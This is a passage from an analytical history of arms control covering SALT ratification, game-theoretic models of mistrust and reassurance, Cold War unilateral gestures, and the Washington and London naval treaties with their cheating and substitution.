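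Nixon gave up little to win domestic support for the SALT I agreement on missile launchers, which the Senate approved by 88 votes to 2 in 1972. To win over the military, he promised money for the Trident submarine and the B-1 bomber, but Henry Kissinger later said the administration was "determined to do" this anyway. Senator Henry Jackson, the leading hawk, settled for demanding that the next agreement set equal limits.

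Jimmy Carter had a harder time with that next agreement, SALT II, which he signed in June 1979. He had cancelled the B-1 and spoken of eliminating all nuclear weapons. Jackson compared the treaty to the appeasement of Hitler at Munich, and the Republican leader in the Senate, Howard Baker, also opposed it. The White House turned to Sam Nunn, a Democrat whom other senators trusted on defence. In August Nunn and two colleagues asked Carter to raise the defence budget by at least 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, instead of the 3 per cent he had requested. Carter resisted, but in December he announced about 4 per cent.

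Nunn was still not fully satisfied. Two weeks later the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and on 3 January 1980 the White House (1980) announced that Carter had asked the Senate to delay its debate. The State Department's *Editorial Note* records that Carter urged his successor, Ronald Reagan, to respect the treaty's terms in the meantime, but the Senate never approved it.

Kreps and colleagues believe Carter came close. They cite the political scientist Dan Caldwell, who concluded that the treaty would have passed in the second half of August 1979. But Edward Rowny, a general who had resigned from the American delegation because he opposed the treaty, said in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' oral history *Edward L. Rowny* that it had about 55 votes and had been "dead in the water" for months before the invasion. Rowny was hardly neutral, and his count may have left out senators who were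 waiting for Nunn. Still, Carter needed 67 votes if every senator voted, and a dozen would have been a lot to gain from one endorsement.

The wider record also favours Republican presidents. In Kreps and colleagues' list of major arms control agreements with Moscow since 1945, Congress approved all nine that Republicans had signed and four of the six that Democrats had signed. The two failures were SALT II and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which the Senate rejected in 1999 with only 7 per cent of Republican votes in favour. With so few treaties, the difference could be due to chance. Votes also can't show whether Republicans distrusted a Democratic president's judgement or simply wanted to deny him a success.

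The concessions a president makes to win ratification can reduce what a treaty achieves. Barack Obama won Senate approval of New START in 2010 after agreeing to a major modernisation of American nuclear forces. If a president has to buy new weapons to get a treaty through the Senate, the country is restraining itself less than the treaty's cuts suggest.

Many rivals of the United States have no such legislature to satisfy. Goldfien (2025), in *To Agree or Not to Agree*, argues that a hawk's credibility matters most when voters can remove a leader who makes a bad deal. In an autocracy, a dove has more freedom to act on a sincere wish for peace. The best pairing would then be a hawk from a democracy and a dove from an autocracy, such as Reagan and Gorbachev, or Menachem Begin of Israel and Anwar Sadat of Egypt. Each also had reason to prefer the other as a partner, because Reagan could win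 support in Washington for a deal and Gorbachev wanted one. But Goldfien's two cases both ended in better relations, so they can't show how often other pairings fail. Nixon also reached an agreement, SALT I, with Leonid Brezhnev, who was much less of a dove than Gorbachev.

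## Doubt about a rival's aims, and signals that reduce it

Two governments can agree on terms and inspections and still keep building weapons, because neither is sure the other really wants restraint. Suppose that, in a stag hunt, mutual restraint is worth 2, arming alone 1, mutual arming 0 and restraining alone −2. If p is the chance that the rival restrains, restraint is worth 4p − 2 on average and arming is worth p, so a state should restrain only if p is above two-thirds.

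Suppose A thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that B has these payoffs too, rather than those of a prisoner's dilemma. Even with these payoffs, B will restrain only if it trusts A. If A puts the chance of that trust at 80 per cent as well, the overall chance that B restrains is 64 per cent. A might have restrained at 80 per cent, but 64 per cent is too low, so it arms.

### How a small doubt grows

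Baliga and Sjöström (2004) carry this reasoning to its conclusion with a formal model in *Arms Races and Negotiations*. Mutual restraint is worth 0 to each state. A state that restrains while its rival arms loses d. A state that arms bears a cost c, and gains µ if its rival restrains. Both sides know d and µ, but each government knows only its own c, which depends on factors like the prestige it attaches to the weapons and what else it could do with the money. A state has stag hunt preferences if its c is above µ, but if its c is below µ, it has prisoner's dilemma preferences and always arms.

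Let d = 100 and µ = 0.9, and let c be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 90. Then only one state in 100 always arms. But a 1 per cent risk of losing 100 makes any state with a cost below about 1.9 arm as well, which raises the share that arm to 2.1 per cent. At that higher risk, states with costs up to about 3.0 also arm, and so on. By the tenth round of this reasoning 16 per cent of states arm, and after about 25 rounds they all do. Both governments can work through these rounds before either has built anything, so they end up in an arms race even though there is a 98 per cent chance that both would have preferred mutual restraint to a lead.

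The fear spreads to everyone only under what Baliga and Sjöström call the multiplier condition, which requires that, for every possible cost c, the chance that the rival's cost is no higher than c is at least c/d. The example meets it, since c/90 is never less than c/100. If nearly all states had costs between 45 and 90 instead, the fear would stop spreading almost at once, because hardly any state would have a cost low enough for a 1 per cent risk to make it arm.

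The doubt must also be mutual. If everyone knew A's cost and it was above 1.9, A could show restraint, expecting B to do the same unless B was one of the few states that always arm. Finally, the model assumes that being caught unarmed is worse than the highest cost of arming. Without that assumption, some states would show restraint whatever their rivals did, which could break the chain.

### What talk can do

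Although a state that plans to arm will also promise restraint, Baliga and Sjöström find that talk which costs nothing and binds nobody can prevent most of these races, because some states do better by sounding hostile. They sort states by their cost of arming into "very tough", "fairly tough" and "normal". The fairly tough ones announce that they are hawks, and all the others say that they are doves. What follows depends on the pair of messages:

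| | B says "dove" | B says "hawk" |
|---|---|---|
| **A says "dove"** | Normal states restrain, very tough states arm | Both arm |
| **A says "hawk"** | Both arm | Both restrain |

A fairly tough state mainly wants to match its rival's choice, so it calls itself a hawk, which lets it predict exactly what the rival will do. A very tough state says "dove" to keep its rival unarmed. A normal state also says "dove", because calling itself a hawk would lead it into more arms races. Since the fairly tough states identify themselves as hawks, they are not among the states that say "dove", and this interrupts the process by which fear of tougher states leads less tough ones to arm. A normal state that hears "dove" may still be facing a very tough state, but it no longer has to worry about the ones in between.

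With the numbers above, 77 per cent of states are normal, 4 per cent fairly tough and 19 per cent very tough. Talk raises the chance of mutual restraint from zero to 59 per cent, but it also creates a 30 per cent chance that one state arms against a rival that trusted it. If a lead is worth only a tenth as much, so that one state in a thousand always arms, the chance of mutual restraint rises to 82 per cent. That chance approaches certainty as such states become rarer still, but a government would have to be very sure of its rival to rely on their being so rare.

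Talk may also achieve nothing, since there is always another equilibrium in which each side ignores what the other says. The historical examples fit the model only loosely. Baliga and Sjöström describe Hitler in 1935 as an insincere dove, Reagan as a hawk, and the British of 1912 as sincere doves whom Germany rebuffed. But every state in the model prefers mutual restraint to a mutual buildup, which was probably not true of Tirpitz.

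Acharya and Ramsay (2013), in *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, are more pessimistic. Their states are unsure about military technology rather than about each other's preferences. Each gets a slightly inaccurate private reading of whether offence or defence has the advantage, and so of whether the game is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. In their simplest example, a state holds back only if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. A state whose reading is close to the border between the two games arms, because there is an even chance that its rival's reading is lower and that the rival will arm. A state with a slightly higher reading expects this and arms too, and the same reasoning applies all the way up the scale. Two states therefore arm even when both are certain that they are in a stag hunt, and certain that the other is certain.

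In Acharya and Ramsay's model, letting one side speak changes nothing, and letting both speak often doesn't help either. The model has leaders reason through endless layers of belief, which Acharya and Ramsay offer as a metaphor for leaders' suspicions rather than a literal description. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky 2023) distinguishes mistrust, which is doubt about a rival's preferences or capabilities, from misunderstanding, which is doubt about what the rival believes. Talk seems better at reducing mistrust than misunderstanding.

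### Concessions that an exploiter would not make

Actions can be more convincing than words if a hostile state would lose more by taking them than a peaceful one would. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), Kydd concludes that two trustworthy states can reassure each other if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. Hostile and peaceful states lose equally if a rival takes advantage of their restraint, but a hostile state also gives up the chance to exploit its rival, which a peaceful state never wanted.

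Yoder and Haynes's *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (2020) sets out Kydd's model with simple payoffs. A peaceful state gets 2 from mutual restraint and 1 from arming alone, while a hostile state gets 1 from mutual restraint and 2 from arming alone. Either type gets 0 if both states arm and −1 if it alone shows restraint. The states play twice, and α measures how much is at stake in the first round compared with the second. Each state believes the other is peaceful with probability t.

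Suppose that peaceful states restrain in the first round and hostile ones arm. A hostile state that pretended to be peaceful would lose α in the first round, whatever its rival was. It would gain 2 in the second if the rival was peaceful and so fell for the trick, which is worth 2t on average. It therefore won't pretend if α is at least 2t. For a peaceful state, the first-round risk costs α(1 − 2t) on average and the prospect of later cooperation is worth 2t, so it takes the risk if α is no more than 2t/(1 − 2t). A concession has to fall between these limits:

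| Initial trust (t) | Smallest first step that a hostile state won't copy | Largest first step that a peaceful state will risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 20% | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 30% | 0.60 | 1.50 |
| 40% | 0.80 | 4.00 |

A suitable first step exists at any level of trust. Kydd uses this to answer the "offensive realists", who think that states can never be confident of each other's intentions and must assume the worst. But when trust is 10 per cent, the step has to be almost exactly the right size, and no government can measure the stakes of a troop withdrawal to within a few per cent.

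Yoder and Haynes had people play this game in a laboratory. Medium-sized steps worked best, as Kydd had predicted. But the players cooperated much less than the model implies, and even the most convincing concessions left them quite unsure about their partners. Low initial trust also did lasting damage, which shouldn't have happened if the players could always find the right first step. Governments face an added difficulty because they are often bargaining while trying to reassure a rival. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, distinguishes signals that one's goals are compatible with a rival's from coercive signals. A government that wants better terms has reason to seem hard to satisfy, and a generous gesture makes it seem easier to satisfy.

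### Osgood's plan and tacit bargaining

The psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a practical programme of reassurance long before these models. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), he suggested that the United States take a series of small conciliatory steps, announcing each beforehand and carrying it out on schedule whether or not Moscow had promised anything in return. The announcement would invite the Soviet Union to respond with a step of its own choosing. The steps should be easy to observe and vary in kind, and none should weaken America's ability to retaliate. If Moscow responded, the next steps could be bolder. If it tried to take advantage, Washington would resist firmly and then resume the programme.

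Unlike tit-for-tat, Osgood's plan continues for a while even if the rival doesn't respond, so a single missed or misread response doesn't end it. By Kydd's reasoning, its weakness is that it insists on safe steps. A hostile United States might also willingly take a step that leaves it fully able to defend itself, so the step may reveal little about its aims. A series of such steps might still add up to a real sacrifice, or draw a response that revealed more.

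In *Arms Races and Cooperation* (1985), Downs, Rocke and Siverson compare three ways of slowing an arms race: unilateral action, tacit bargaining and negotiation. Which is suitable depends on what both sides want and what each can find out. They list four sources of uncertainty: deliberate deception, poor intelligence, ambiguous moves, and leaders' imperfect control over their own forces. Formal talks give a government a chance to explain an ambiguous move, but also more opportunities to deceive.

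A state can act unilaterally without disarming, for instance by building defences, but its rival's reaction is hard to predict. Downs and colleagues consider a defence that makes each of the rival's weapons 10 per cent less effective. The rival now gets less for its money, which is a reason to buy less, but it also needs more weapons to do the same job. If its demand for military effect falls by about 10 per cent, it builds roughly as many weapons as before, but if demand falls by only 5 per cent, it builds more.

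In tacit bargaining, a state tries to influence its rival's choices through its own behaviour instead of through diplomats. Downs and Rocke, in *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control*, cite a 1985 proposal by the physicist Richard Garwin. The United States would temporarily disable half its nuclear forces by sending half its submarines to the Antarctic, piling 20 metres of earth on half its Minuteman silos and mothballing half its bombers. If the Soviet Union did the same within six weeks, the cut would become permanent.

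Downs and Rocke ran computer simulations of such bargaining. One of their rivals always matches the other side's last move, a second keeps building regardless, and a third answers a cut with a smaller one. Biased estimates of the other side's production were a serious obstacle. Suppose A and B each build 100 missiles a year, and each matches what it thinks the other built but overestimates that number by 20 per cent. If A cuts its production to 50, B thinks A built 60 and builds 60 itself. A then thinks B built 72 and builds 72, and after two more replies production is back above 100. Downs and Rocke thought it would be historically naive to assume less bias than they did, and found that more bias would make tacit bargaining almost impossible.

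### The gestures of 1963

On 10 June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy announced at American University in Washington that the United States would not be the first to resume nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Soviet newspapers printed the speech in full, and Moscow soon stopped jamming the Voice of America. Khrushchev said that the Soviet Union was ending production of strategic bombers. The two governments agreed in June to set up a hotline, and in August they signed the partial test ban. In October Kennedy approved a large wheat sale to the Soviet Union. The exchange continued after his death, and in April 1964 Lyndon Johnson and Khrushchev announced on the same day that they would cut production of material for nuclear weapons.

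The sociologist Amitai Etzioni, who had proposed a plan much like Osgood's, called this the "Kennedy experiment". The steps were public and sequential, and each side responded to the other's. Baliga and Sjöström suggest that both leaders may have been sincere doves.

Most of the gestures required little sacrifice, though. The United States had just finished a long series of atmospheric tests and had little need for another. It also had more enriched uranium than it could use, and Western observers thought the Soviet Union was phasing out its bombers anyway. Each side could detect a breach of the test ban from outside, but neither could inspect the other's bomber factories or uranium plants, so neither could verify the other's promises about production.

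The fright over Cuba could explain much of the improvement, as could Khrushchev's worsening quarrel with China, which gave him a reason to seek calm in the West. The test ban came out of five years of negotiation. If the gestures reassured anyone, they had little effect on the main arms race, because both sides kept building missiles. The United States finished deploying 1,000 Minuteman missiles in 1967, and by 1970 the Soviet Union had overtaken it in long-range land-based missiles.

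### Gorbachev's troop cuts

Gorbachev took a much larger step at the United Nations on 7 December 1988. He said the Soviet Union would unilaterally cut its armed forces by 500,000 troops within two years. Six tank divisions would leave East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, along with assault-landing and river-crossing units. In all, Soviet forces in Europe would lose 10,000 tanks.

These cuts come closer to Kydd's kind of signal. River-crossing units stationed near the border are most useful to an army that plans to advance, so an aggressor would have been reluctant to withdraw them. The Soviet Union could also bear the risk. By NATO's count, the Warsaw Pact had about 51,500 tanks in Europe to NATO's 16,400, so it would still have had well over twice as many after the cuts. The size of the cuts surprised American intelligence. Douglas MacEachin, who ran the CIA's Soviet analysis, told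 senators at the time that anyone who had predicted them would have been thought crazy.

Gorbachev's unilateral cuts did not convince everyone. In January 1989 Brent Scowcroft, President Bush's new national security adviser, said publicly that Gorbachev might be trying to make trouble within the Western alliance. The Soviet Union's allies announced cuts of their own, but NATO did not respond with an equivalent unilateral reduction. In May Bush instead proposed limiting American and Soviet troops in Europe to 275,000 each, which would have required the Soviet Union to withdraw about ten times as many troops as the United States. The two alliances agreed on equal limits for tanks and other heavy weapons in the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, signed in November 1990.

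Western governments could watch Soviet tank divisions leave Central Europe, and the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe later brought inspections, but no inspectors checked the Soviet cut of 500,000 troops worldwide. Before the treaty was signed, the Soviet army also moved tens of thousands of tanks, guns and armoured vehicles east of the Urals, where the treaty's limits didn't apply. Much of this equipment still existed, though it was further from Germany.

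The Soviet economy was in trouble, so Gorbachev might have cut the army to save money even if nobody in the West had been watching. A cut made for that reason can still reassure a rival, since it shows that the government values something more than its capacity to attack. But sceptics feared that a hostile Soviet Union that was short of money would make the same cut to recover its strength.

Western opinion had also begun to change before the speech. That June, Snyder (1988) asked in *The Gorbachev Revolution* whether Soviet expansionism was waning, and saw Gorbachev's proposals to restructure both alliances' armies as a more fundamental departure than the INF Treaty. Changes inside the Soviet Union, such as the release of the physicist Andrei Sakharov from internal exile in 1986, had also impressed American officials. Such reforms don't make a country easier to attack, so a leader can make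 big ones without the danger that limits military concessions. But they are less direct evidence of foreign aims, because a government that frees its dissidents may still want to expand abroad.

Governments have reasons to manipulate the information they send each other, as Bowen (2021) notes in *Getting Your Message Across*, and the prospects for cooperation often depend on whether policymakers believe a rival's signals. Forsberg (1999), in *Power, interests and trust*, describes the end of the Cold War as a story of growing trust. The effect of the troop cuts is difficult to separate from that of Gorbachev later letting the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall in 1989, which was a far larger concession than 10,000 tanks.

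### Tactical weapons in 1991

The fastest exchange came at the end of the Cold War. On 27 September 1991, five weeks after a coup failed in Moscow, Bush announced that the United States would bring home and destroy all its nuclear artillery shells and warheads for short-range missiles. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. He called on the Soviet Union to do the same. Gorbachev replied on 5 October with a very similar list, and in January 1992 Boris Yeltsin confirmed and extended those commitments for Russia.

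Thousands of weapons moved within months, whereas the START treaty on long-range weapons had taken nine years to negotiate. By May 1992 the tactical warheads in the other former Soviet republics had gone to Russia, and in July Bush said the American withdrawal was complete. But the pledges included no inspections and no agreed count of the weapons each side started with. Outside estimates of the Soviet stockpile differed by thousands. American officials have since accused Russia of failing to keep all its promises, which Russia denies, and neither side can prove its case from shared records.

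Neither government probably took much of a risk. Germany had united and the Warsaw Pact had dissolved, so American short-range missiles in Germany could have hit little except friendly countries. Washington's greatest worry was that Moscow would lose control of its warheads as the Soviet Union broke up, and Moscow had reason to share it. Each was probably better off withdrawing these weapons even if the other did not. If so, the exchange shows that governments can act quickly when they want the same thing, but it is weak evidence about how they might learn to trust each other. Bush's announcement may still have helped by giving Gorbachev, and then Yeltsin, political cover for a withdrawal that their military might have resisted.

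### Change at home

In Kydd's account, a state gradually convinces its rival that it is peaceful. Vaynman argues in *Enemies in Agreement* that doubt can be enough to make arms control agreements more likely, even if nobody can tell whether a state's new leaders are better or worse than the old ones. Foreign governments become less sure of what they thought they knew about a state when its leaders or cabinet change, or when mass protests break out.

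Suppose an agreement is worth 4 to a state if its rival complies and −10 if the rival cheats. Strict monitoring costs 1, and limits the total loss from a cheating rival to 2. With no agreement worth 0, the state's expected payoffs are:

| Chance that the rival would comply | Restraint without monitoring | Restraint with strict monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −8.6 | −1.5 |
| 50% | −3.0 | 0.5 |
| 80% | 1.2 | 2.0 |
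| 90% | 2.6 | 2.5 |

A state that is nearly certain its rival would cheat will not sign an agreement. If political upheaval in the rival state raises the chance of compliance from 10 to 50 per cent, an agreement with strict monitoring becomes worth trying. Vaynman calls this "risking". A state that is 90 per cent sure its rival will comply does best with informal restraint. If its confidence falls to 80 per cent, it wants some monitoring and so has a reason to write a formal agreement. Vaynman calls this "hedging" and expects such agreements to rely on light measures, such as exchanges of information.

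The INF Treaty is an example of risking. In Miami on 10 September 1987, Reagan's advisers argued in front of him about how much verification to demand and whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate. Gorbachev's advisers had been writing memoranda about Reagan's weakness after the Iran–Contra scandal and the Republican defeat in the 1986 elections. *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* (Egel and Vaynman 2021) uses the treaty as evidence that rivals can reach agreements while relations are tense. Each side needs to believe that the other sees some benefit in a deal, but it need not believe the other will keep its word.

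The American half of this account has better support than the Soviet half. Vaynman acknowledges that precise accounts are scarce, and infers that Soviet leaders "must have wondered" whether Washington had become serious. The case also doesn't separate the effect of uncertainty about a rival from the effect of good news about it. By September 1987 Gorbachev had already accepted inspections and stopped tying the treaty to missile defence, so the Americans were less confident in their old opinions but also had some evidence that he was different.

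To test the theory more broadly, Vaynman compiled a list of about 225 arms control agreements since 1713. A single agreement is weak evidence, because negotiations often last for years and one government or the other usually has some upheaval in that time. A better test compares periods with and without upheaval, including those that produced no agreement. The early 1980s fit the theory poorly, because three Soviet leaders died between November 1982 and March 1985, yet the superpowers reached no major arms agreement and the talks on intermediate-range missiles broke down. Vaynman claims only that upheaval makes agreements more likely on average, so one such period doesn't refute the theory. One could also reply that Andropov and Chernenko came from the same old guard as Brezhnev, and so gave Washington little reason to doubt what it already believed. But that reply depends on knowing what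 kind of leaders they were, and Vaynman argues that change can make an agreement possible before anyone knows what the new leaders are like.

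## The naval treaties of 1922 to 1936

A change of leaders can end an agreement as well as make one possible. From 1922 Britain, the United States and Japan limited their navies by treaty, and all three largely kept to the limits for more than a decade. The treaty system collapsed after leaders with different aims took control of Japanese policy.

### The race after 1918

The three powers had fought on the same side in the First World War, and after it all three planned to build more capital ships. In 1916 Congress had authorised sixteen, to give the United States a navy equal to any other. In 1919, according to the U.S. Navy, President Wilson proposed more than 50 further first-line vessels. Japan was working towards an "eight-eight fleet" of eight modern battleships and eight battle cruisers.

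Britain first tried restraint on its own. At the end of the First World War it cancelled three battle cruisers, and the prime minister, David Lloyd George, hoped that the United States would slow its building in return. It did not, and in the winter of 1920–21 his ministers reluctantly decided to start building again. They were worried because the Admiralty expected that by 1928 the United States would have 24 modern capital ships and Japan 16, while Britain would have built 13 (Goldstein and Maurer, *The Washington Conference, 1921-22*, 1994).

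None of the three could easily afford this buildup. Admiral Jellicoe, whom the British government had sent to survey the empire's defences, wanted 16 capital ships in the Pacific alone, which would cost £14 million a year to run, and Britain already owed the United States a huge war debt. The navy took close to a third of Japan's national budget in 1921. Japan's navy minister, Kato Tomosaburo, had told a parliamentary committee two years earlier that his country could not keep up with the Americans. The United States had the money, but Congress was more interested in cutting taxes and paying off debt. All three governments therefore had good reason to rank R, mutual restraint, above P, a mutual buildup.

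### Hughes's offer

The American Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington on 12 November 1921. The delegates expected a speech of welcome. Instead, as The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* recounts, he listed by name the ships he wanted each country to give up. The text in Harding and Hughes (1921), in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, asks for the following:

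| | New ships to abandon | Total to scrap, old and new (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| **United States** | 15 | 845,740 |
| **Britain** | 4 | 583,375 |
| **Japan** | 7 | 448,928 |

No country would start another capital ship for ten years, and the remaining American, British and Japanese fleets would be in a ratio of about 5:5:3. The United States had already spent $330 million on its fifteen unfinished ships.

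Because the plan required no power to disarm first, it avoided the difficulty that later helped defeat the Baruch Plan. The treaty that followed gave each power six months to make its surplus ships unfit for war and another year to finish scrapping them. Many of the ships were still unfinished, so giving them up did not suddenly leave any power exposed.

Hughes also had an alternative if the others refused. President Harding told a journalist that the United States would then race, and he expected a refusal to persuade Congress to pay for it. The timing also helped, because governments find it much harder to scrap a finished ship than an unfinished one. John H. Maurer calculates in Goldstein and Maurer's collection that after another year, three of the American battleships would have been close to completion and seven more capital ships over half finished. Japan soon showed how hard it was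 to give up a finished ship when it insisted on keeping the *Mutsu*, a powerful battleship it had rushed to complete. To balance it, the Americans finished two extra battleships and the British built two new ones.

### Sixty per cent or seventy

Japan's admirals wanted 70 per cent of American strength, and Hughes was offering 60. The historian Sadao Asada shows in the same collection that this gap followed from a calculation both navies made, that a fleet crossing the Pacific to attack would need about one and a half times the defender's strength. If Japan had 70 per cent, the American fleet would be 1.43 times as large, which was too small to attack with confidence. At 60 per cent it would be 1.67 times as large, which was above the required ratio.

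In Fearon's terms, the American and Japanese navies agreed that m, the advantage an attacker needs, was about 1.5. They could not agree on a fleet ratio because any ratio that made Japan safe also made the American war plan unworkable.

The negotiators avoided this problem by raising m. The United States, Britain and Japan agreed to build no new fortifications or naval bases on most of their Pacific islands. The ban covered Guam, the Philippines, Hong Kong and Formosa, but not Hawaii, Singapore or Japan's main islands. An American fleet that reached Japanese waters would have no well-defended base nearby for repairs and fuel, so a lead of 1.67 to 1 gave it less of an advantage. An American critic quoted in Teaching American History's *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties* (1922) thought the quarrel over ratios was "a cloud of dust" that hid Japan's real objective. Japan did gain a strong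 defensive position, though Congress had already shown little wish to pay for large bases in the western Pacific.

Hughes had another advantage because a small American code-breaking bureau in New York, run by Herbert Yardley, was secretly reading Japanese telegrams. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *The Many Lives of Herbert O. Yardley*, the bureau decoded on 2 December a message that Tokyo had sent four days earlier, authorising its delegates to accept 5:5:3 if pressed. Hughes kept pressing, and the delegates accepted the ratio about a week later.

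In Fearon's bargaining model, states hold out partly because they don't know the least the other side would accept. Yardley removed that uncertainty for one side, but he probably affected the treaty's terms more than the chance of reaching one. Kato Tomosaburo, who led the Japanese delegation, had already decided when he heard Hughes's speech that Japan would have to accept the plan. The dispute was over 52,500 tons, which was a tenth of the American allowance and less than the tonnage of two battleships. Documents published by Aberystwyth University show that British code-breakers also read Japanese telegrams at the next successful conference, in London in 1930.

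The five powers signed on 6 February 1922. The limits, from the text in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), were:

| | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| **United States** | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| **Britain** | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| **Japan** | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| **France** | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| **Italy** | 175,000 | 60,000 |

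No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry a gun larger than 16 inches. The treaty would run until the end of 1936, and then until two years after any member gave notice. Separate agreements replaced the Anglo-Japanese alliance, which had worried Washington, and promised all countries equal access to trade with China.

### Checking compliance without inspectors

The treaty did not provide for inspections, but it required the parties to tell each other when they laid down a replacement ship and how big it was. The British Admiralty thought inspections unnecessary for counting ships or measuring guns. Coe and Vaynman quote a French view from the conference that a country could hardly prepare a dockyard and lay a keel "without the world knowing it".

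A battleship also took years to build. If a country had secretly started one, its rivals would probably have found out long before the ship could fight, so the country might never have received T, the payoff from arming alone.

The weight of ships was harder to check than their number. Japan's heavy cruisers exceeded the 10,000-ton limit by about a thousand tons or more, partly by design and partly because the designers miscalculated. Italy also cheated. When its cruiser *Gorizia* had to put in at Gibraltar for repairs in 1936, the British dockyard could see that it was well over the limit. If all twelve of Japan's heavy cruisers were a thousand tons overweight, the total excess was roughly one extra cruiser. But an overweight ship is usually better armoured or faster than one within the limit, so it could still have surprised its rivals in battle. The largest violations were two battleships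 that Italy began in 1934, which ended up at over 40,000 tons, but neither was ready until 1940.

The British complained that the Americans were stretching the rules on modernising old battleships. The Americans suspected Japan of secretly fortifying the Pacific islands it had taken from Germany. Historians have found little sign of major military works there before the treaty expired, but the suspicion lasted because foreigners could rarely visit. Compliance was much harder to check on a remote atoll than in a British shipyard.

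### Cruisers in place of battleships

When an agreement limits one weapon, rivals may move their effort to another, a process called substitution. Hughes had foreseen this and asked for limits on cruisers, destroyers and submarines as well. France refused, because it had accepted a small battle fleet only on condition that its smaller ships were not limited. Britain wanted cruisers to protect its trade routes and had privately decided to refuse too, but France's refusal meant it did not have to say so.

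The 1922 treaty limited cruisers to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns. Most existing cruisers were much smaller, but navies began building new ones up to the limit. Britain and Japan soon had large programmes under way, and the United States had built eight of these "heavy cruisers" by the end of the decade.

Japan's planners intended to use heavy cruisers and long-range submarines to attack the American fleet on its way across the Pacific. At the treaty's tonnages, sinking a tenth of the American battle fleet would reduce it from 1.67 to 1.5 times the size of Japan's, the level at which Japan thought it could hold out. Substitution therefore let Japan work at undoing the ratio without building more battleships.

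In 1927 President Coolidge called a conference in Geneva to extend the 5:5:3 ratio to smaller warships. It failed, mainly because Britain and the United States disagreed over cruisers. Britain said it needed 50 to 70 for its empire, regardless of how many other navies had. The Americans wanted equality at a much lower level and preferred heavy cruisers, since they had few bases and needed long-range ships. Battleships had been easier to limit because each navy wanted them mainly to fight the other's battleships, so a ratio made sense to both sides. Japan's delegates were ready to settle for 65 per cent in cruisers and destroyers, but the navy ministry in Tokyo overruled them. In 1929 Congress authorised 15 more cruisers.

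President Hoover and Ramsay MacDonald, the British prime minister, wanted a deal more than their admirals did. The London treaty of April 1930 allowed the United States 18 heavy cruisers, Britain 15 and Japan 12. Japan was again held to about 60 per cent in this class, but it got 70 per cent in light cruisers and destroyers and equality in submarines, which brought its overall share to just under 70 per cent. The Americans also agreed not to finish their last three heavy cruisers until 1936 or later. NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* records that the parties postponed new capital ships until after 1936. France and Italy stayed out of the cruiser limits because France would not accept equality with Italy.

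Competition shifted again, this time to smaller gaps in the treaties. The 1922 treaty had not counted carriers of 10,000 tons or less, so Japan began one of about 8,000 tons, the *Ryujo*, just before the London treaty closed the loophole. Japan built the *Mogami* class as light cruisers with 6-inch guns but designed them to take 8-inch guns later, which it fitted in 1939 and 1940. The London treaty also exempted most ships under 600 tons, so Japanese designers put a destroyer's weapons on a much smaller hull. One of these boats, the *Tomozuru*, capsized in a storm in March 1934, and about 100 of its crew died.

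The *Tomozuru* is an extreme example of a more general advantage of the treaties. If a navy would freely choose battleships, whatever it buys instead is probably worth less to it, so the limits reduce the threat somewhat even if the navy spends just as much. But this reasoning depends on admirals knowing what the substitutes are worth. The treaty let the United States and Japan convert unfinished capital ships into aircraft carriers, which most admirals then regarded as support for the battle fleet. Two of the six carriers that attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the *Akagi* and *Kaga*, were conversions of this kind.

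### Warheads in place of missiles

The political scientist Hedley Bull studied the naval treaties during the strategic arms talks between Washington and Moscow, and warned that limits on missiles might also shift competition into whatever they left unrestricted. This happened under SALT I, which limited launchers but not warheads. Both sides deployed missiles with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which allowed one missile to hit several separate targets.

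| | Launchers converted | Separate targets before | Separate targets after |
|---|---|---|---|
| **United States, by the late 1970s** | 1,046 | 1,046 | about 6,600 |
| **Soviet Union, by the mid-1980s** | 818 | 818 | about 5,800 |

The American figure comes from 550 Minuteman III missiles with three warheads each and 496 Poseidon submarine missiles with about ten each. The Soviet figure comes from 308 SS-18s with ten, 360 SS-19s with six and 150 SS-17s with four.

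SALT I was only partly responsible for this, since the United States had already flight-tested these warheads in 1968 and begun deploying them in 1970. In the 1970 talks, the United States offered to ban testing and deployment, but only with inspections that the Soviet Union was bound to refuse. The Soviet Union offered to ban production and deployment but not testing, which would have let it catch up with American testing. Henry Kissinger said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about what a world of such missiles would be like.

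This substitution did more harm than the one from battleships to cruisers. At two warheads per silo, the Soviet Union would have needed 2,108 single-warhead missiles to cover the 1,054 American silos, and it had about 1,600. With ten warheads each, its 308 SS-18s alone could cover every silo with more than 900 warheads left over. A missile with ten warheads is also a more tempting target, because destroying one silo removes all ten. Each side now had more reason to strike first in a crisis, although both still had submarines that would survive.

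As with cruisers, later negotiators had to seek limits on what the first agreement had left unrestricted. SALT II would have capped the number of MIRVed missiles and the warheads on each type, and START limited warheads directly.

### Why Japan left

Kato Tomosaburo had defended the 1922 treaty by arguing that Japan would lose a naval race. His chief naval adviser, Kato Kanji (no relation), drew the opposite lesson from American wealth. He reasoned that Japan needed a large fleet in peacetime because the United States could turn its factories to war production quickly. On the day Japan accepted 60 per cent, a witness saw Kato Kanji in tears, shouting that war with America had begun.

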